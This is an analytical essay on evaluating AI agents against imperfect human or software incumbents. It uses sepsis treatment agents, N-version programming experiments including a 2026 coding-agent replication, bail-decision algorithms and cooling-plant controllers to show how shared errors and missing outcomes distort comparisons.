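When doctors do see a recommendation, they often follow only part of it. Sivaraman and colleagues had 24 intensive care clinicians choose treatments for patients from past records, with the AI Clinician's advice on screen. Some ignored the advice throughout, some relied on at least part of it every time, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others adapted the recommendations, for example by following one part and delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

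Doctors who accept only some of the AI Clinician's advice follow a policy that nobody has evaluated, because estimates of the agent's value assume that they follow it completely. If a doctor accepts the lower fluid dose but not the vasopressor recommended with it, the patient may get less support than under either the doctor's own plan or the agent's. Once doctors receive advice, the records of their decisions also no longer show what they would have chosen alone. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is one example of continuing research on such effects.

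### Agreement among survivors

Recent work still uses agreement with doctors as a measure of quality. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write reward functions for medical agents, then trained the agents on them. One of their measures is how often an agent's choice matched the doctor's among patients who survived, because they reason that an agent with high agreement has learned from successful treatment.

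For sepsis, where the agents again chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, the best version of their method agreed with doctors on 27.7% of decisions. Agents trained on hand-designed rewards scored between 25.4% and 27.5%. The gain of 0.2 percentage points over the best of them is smaller than the variation between runs. Agreement on vasopressors alone was about 78% for every method. Li and colleagues note that only 35% of patients in an earlier version of the same database ever received a vasopressor, so an agent that never gave one might score about as well.

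Survival is a poor guide to whether treatment was good. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a robust patient may survive poor decisions and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Most sepsis patients in these databases survive, so the agent's agreement with doctors on survivors is also close to its agreement with them on all patients. The figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for patients who died, although differences in severity would still distort the comparison. Like any measure of agreement, this one also favours an agent that copies the doctors.

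Xu and colleagues also report that their agent's estimated value for sepsis was 77% better than the doctors', using weighted importance sampling. They calculated it with a reward function that another language model had written, so the 77% refers to that reward and not to survival. They call the method unbiased, but Gottesman and colleagues and Riachi and colleagues both explain that its weighting introduces bias. The agents now decide every hour instead of every four hours, so matching histories are even rarer. If decisions were independent, an agent that agreed with doctors 28% of the time would match all 24 decisions in a day for about one patient in 20 trillion.

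## What an imperfect incumbent can and cannot show

By Festor and colleagues' standards, the AI Clinician and the doctors each made about 20,000 unsafe choices in nearly a million decisions, so neither's choices could be assumed correct when checking the other's. What engineers can learn from comparing two such controllers depends on how often each is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same decision.

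### Which side is at fault

Take a decision with two options, such as whether to start another chiller, and suppose one option is right. The agent chooses wrongly at rate a and the incumbent at rate b, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

D = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

The agent is at fault in a share a(1 − b)/D of these disagreements.

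If a is 2% and b is 10%, the agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and the incumbent makes 1,000. On average, both controllers give the same wrong answer in 20 decisions. That leaves 180 decisions in which only the agent is wrong and 980 in which only the incumbent is, so the controllers disagree in 11.6% of decisions. The agent is wrong in about 15.5% of those disagreements. An engineer who assumed that the incumbent was always right would misjudge more than five in six of them.

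The next table keeps the incumbent's error rate at 10% and improves the agent.

| Agent's error rate | Disagreement rate | Agent at fault | Disagreements to review per agent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 14.0% | 32% | 3 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 15.5% | 6 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% | 112 |

In every row, the comparison exposes 90% of the agent's mistakes, because the incumbent gets those cases right. But as the agent improves, the incumbent's mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements. Someone has to review the disagreements, and will misjudge some of them. In the bottom row, 100,000 decisions by the agent would produce 10,080 disagreements, with the agent at fault in 90. A reviewer who judged 95% of them correctly would blame the agent about 585 times and be right about 86 times.

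The disagreement rate, D, is also a poor measure of the agent's progress. Halving the agent's errors from 2% to 1% lowers D by less than a percentage point. An engineer who knew the incumbent's error rate, b, exactly could calculate the agent's error rate as a = (D − b)/(1 − 2b), but a small error in b changes the result substantially. If D is 11.6%, the formula gives 3.2% when b is 9% and 0.8% when b is 11%.

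With more than two options, the controllers can disagree and both be wrong. Reviewers of choices among 25 dose combinations therefore need to be able to answer "neither".

### Mistakes that both controllers make

The assumption that the two controllers err independently was optimistic. If their error rates are a and b, and both are wrong in a share c of cases, the disagreement rate on a two-way choice is a + b − 2c. With error rates still at 2% and 10%, raising c from 0.2% to 1.5% lowers the disagreement rate from 11.6% to 9%, and the agent is at fault in only 5.6% of disagreements. The agent looks better on both measures although its error rate hasn't changed, and the comparison now misses three quarters of its mistakes.

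A shared sensor is the simplest cause, since both controllers act on the same wrong reading. A shared specification has the same effect. For example, both cooling controllers broke limits that were set too tight.

Training on the incumbent's decisions is worse, because the agent then learns the mistakes directly. Suppose an operator is wrong in 10% of cases, 6% from habit and 4% from random slips. An agent that copies the operator's usual action in each state will reproduce the habit but not the slips. It will disagree with the operator in 4% of cases and be right in all of them. Judged by those disagreements, the agent would look perfect, but its real error rate is 6%.

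Two controllers can fail together even if they share nothing but the task, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each controller is wrong in 1% of easy cases and 21% of hard ones, and 5% of cases are hard. Each is then wrong in 2% of cases overall. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong in 4 cases per 10,000. If their errors were independent only within the easy cases and within the hard ones, both would be wrong in 23 per 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee published a general theory of this effect for software in 1985.

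### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Independent failures matter to software engineers who use N-version programming. Separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with the 27 student programs mentioned earlier.

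The task was a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. In the main run of a million inputs, the researchers compared each program's results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

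The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of shared failures at 127 if the programs failed independently, about 100 standard deviations below the number observed.

Knight and Leveson describe some of the shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in borderline cases with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie in a line with the reference point in the middle. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half the faults involved at least two programs, and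 the researchers blamed none of those on the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students persistently criticized the experiment. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. The critics argued that, by that standard, the 1986 programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which there was only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance.

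Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted identical faults, whereas voting depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs. Different faults can also make programs fail on the same inputs, and the six-program study had not tested for such failures. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later developed 20 programs by a method close to the critics' own, ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

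The reply is persuasive about independence, but it left open whether a stricter process would at least reduce the number of shared failures, because nobody had run the controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson suspected that a stricter process might not help, since the critics' 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms and left the teams little room to differ. Similarly, writing the rules for a plant in great detail removes ambiguity but gives every controller the same blind spots.

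Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to tools from five product families, running 23 models, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
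| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million tests, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are nearly in a line, even though a small circle could contain them. Programs from different companies and in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

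The last row of the table gives voting some support. Voting among three programs cut the students' failure rate by a factor of about 17, although the rate would have fallen to roughly one per million if the programs had failed independently. For the AI tools, the factor was only three, because many trios contained two programs with the same mistake and failed on the same 419 tests. Ron and colleagues emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 of those must have contained at least two flawless programs, which the third could not outvote, so only about 1,500 succeeded because of voting.

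### Human operators as the yardstick

When people are in charge, the incumbent is a mix of policies. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. An agent that disagrees with one operator may therefore have agreed with another operator on a different shift.

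The one use of this inconsistency is to estimate b. Engineers can show the same cases to two operators separately. On a two-way choice with one right answer, one operator must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree in 18% of cases, their average error rate is at least 9%. It is 10% if their mistakes are independent, and higher if they tend to make the same mistakes. This test takes a few days of the operators' time and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

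Operators may also use information that the log lacks, and a reviewer who reads only the log will then tend to side with the agent. Many of the operators' decisions that can't be explained from the log are probably noise, but evidence from bail courts suggests that a few people use unrecorded information well.

### When the log has outcomes for only one choice

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether released defendants came back to court, but nobody can find out whether the jailed ones would have. Outcomes are therefore recorded only for people whom judges considered safe, and an algorithm can't be scored on the rest by looking up what happened. Industrial logs have the same gap. If an operator shuts down every pump that sounds rough, nobody can tell from the log which of them would have kept running.

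Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to get around this problem in their study of bail decisions. They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear. Their remedy relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average.

In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to appear. Strict judges release 80, and 15 fail to appear. The algorithm picks the ten people it considers riskiest from the 90 the lenient judges released, all of whom have recorded outcomes. If six of those ten failed to appear, removing the ten leaves 80 people and 12 failures. The algorithm has then done better than the strict judges, who had 15 failures at the same release rate, and the comparison required no guesses about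 anyone in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the algorithm ranked everyone, including the people judges had jailed. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. This simulation needs outcomes for the jailed people, so it assumes that they would have behaved like released people with similar records. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons that nobody wrote down, the algorithm's results will look too good.

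Even the narrower comparison doesn't test the algorithm alone. In the example, the algorithm benefited from lenient judges' earlier decisions to jail ten people, perhaps partly because of how those people behaved in court. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm's score leaves out. If a judge fears that someone will be violent and jails them despite a low risk of missing court, that decision is a mistake only by the algorithm's measure.

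Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes differently. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. Among defendants with a risk score below a given cutoff, some judges release most and others release nearly all, so the researchers could plot misconduct against the share released and extend the line to 100%. The value at 100% estimates how many would miss court or be arrested again if the algorithm released them all. If the cutoff is set so that the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as a given judge, the comparison doesn't count mere leniency as a mistake.

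On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by tossing a coin.

To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded information. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm that predicted their decisions, which suggests that they were using information outside the record. The other judges did worse than their algorithm. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A plant could run the same test on its operators. If an operator outperforms a model that predicts their decisions, the plant has reason to find out what they know before replacing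 them.

Experiments in courtrooms have found less benefit from algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. Showing the score to a judge did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. This makes the New York result harder to generalise but doesn't refute it, since the algorithm, the decision and the measure of accuracy were all different. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the field, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

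### When the incumbent becomes the target

A comparison can do harm if a team treats disagreements as defects to remove. In the first example, the agent was wrong in 2% of cases and the incumbent in 10%. If engineers retrain the agent until it matches the incumbent everywhere, they will correct 180 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and introduce 980 new ones. The agent's error rate will rise to 10%, and the comparison will show complete agreement. A safety system that hands control back to the incumbent at every disagreement has the same effect. Something similar can happen more gradually if reviewers label each departure from the old rules as a fault and somebody later adds those labels to the training data.

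The agent can also influence a human incumbent. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame for a mistake. Operators who know that their manager will ask about every disagreement have a similar reason to go along with the agent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the agent is right.

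Relaxing limits to match the incumbent's behavior is risky for a different reason. Suppose a plant has 20 operators, and each has one unsafe habit that the other 19 avoid. If a team relaxes every limit that any operator has broken, the agent can combine all 20 habits, which no operator ever did. Relaxing the limits also hides unsafe behavior from later comparisons, because neither controller then breaks a rule. Teams should therefore keep each original limit on file, with the reason for changing it, and continue to count how often the plant crosses it.

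### Settling a disagreement without trusting either side

Engineers who check only disagreements will never find a mistake that both controllers make, so they should also check a random sample of agreements. The sample can be smaller when the controllers' errors are more strongly linked, because shared mistakes are then more common. In the independent example, the controllers share 20 mistakes in 8,840 agreements, and a reviewer would need to check about 1,300 agreements to have a 95% chance of seeing one. In the linked example, they share 150 mistakes in 9,100 agreements, and the reviewer would need to check only about 180 for the same chance.

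**Physical checks** are the best way to settle a dispute over a fact. A technician with a calibrated thermometer can determine in an hour whether the water is at 45°F or 47°F, and a clamp meter can do the same for a motor's power draw. These checks are cheap and can expose a fault in a sensor that both controllers rely on, provided the instrument is calibrated separately. But they only measure present conditions, so they can't settle a dispute about last August or show which of two acceptable temperatures will cost less over a season.

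**Blinded expert review**, already part of a good shadow run, can handle past cases and questions of judgement. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 1,160 disagreements in the first example would take 193 hours. A random sample of 200 would take 33 hours and, if the reviewers were always right, would estimate the agent's share of the fault to within about five percentage points. Showing some cases twice, with the actions in the opposite order, helps to measure how consistent the reviewers are.

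Blinding often fails in practice, because a setpoint of exactly 44°F every day reveals which decisions came from the old rules. More seriously, the experts usually learned the trade from the people who wrote those rules or the operators who follow them, so they may recognise a careless mistake by the incumbent and still reject an unfamiliar strategy that works. Reviewers from another plant or company are therefore worth the extra cost.

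A third controller can narrow the search for the agent's mistakes. Suppose it errs 5% of the time, independently of the other two. The agent is right in 99% of the cases where the third controller agrees with it against the incumbent, and wrong in 78% of the cases where the third controller agrees with the incumbent. An engineer could review only the second group, about 220 cases instead of 1,160, and still find 171 of the 180 agent mistakes in the full set.

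Those figures no longer hold if the third controller shares the incumbent's faults. If it makes only mistakes that the incumbent also makes, the two will wrongly outvote the agent in 5% of all cases, and a majority vote will be worse than the agent alone. A second model trained on the same plant's logs could easily share the incumbent's faults in this way.

AI tools have made extra controllers easy to write, but how much they help depends on where they come from. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30%. For a third opinion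 on a cooling plant, a calculation from the physics of the chillers is probably a better choice than another learned model. It may be less accurate overall, but its errors are less likely to coincide with those of the other controllers.

**Small live trials** are the only one of these methods that shows what happens after the agent's action. The most efficient design picks at random between the two actions whenever the controllers disagree, and leaves the other decisions alone. This measures the effect of each choice on its own, so testing a strategy whose benefits take hours to appear requires leaving one controller in charge for longer.

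The main drawback of testing both controllers is the time it takes. Suppose energy use varies by 10% between comparable days, and the agent saves 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that saving at the usual 5% significance level, the owner would need about 174 days under each controller, or most of a year in total. During that time, somebody has to accept the results of whichever action is worse. That is tolerable if the result is a slightly larger electricity bill, but not if it could harm a patient or wreck a chiller.

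Trials are of little use for estimating the risk of rare disasters. US aviation rules require failures of critical airliner systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. Running two programs and multiplying their failure rates doesn't avoid the problem, because the multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that for failures this rare.
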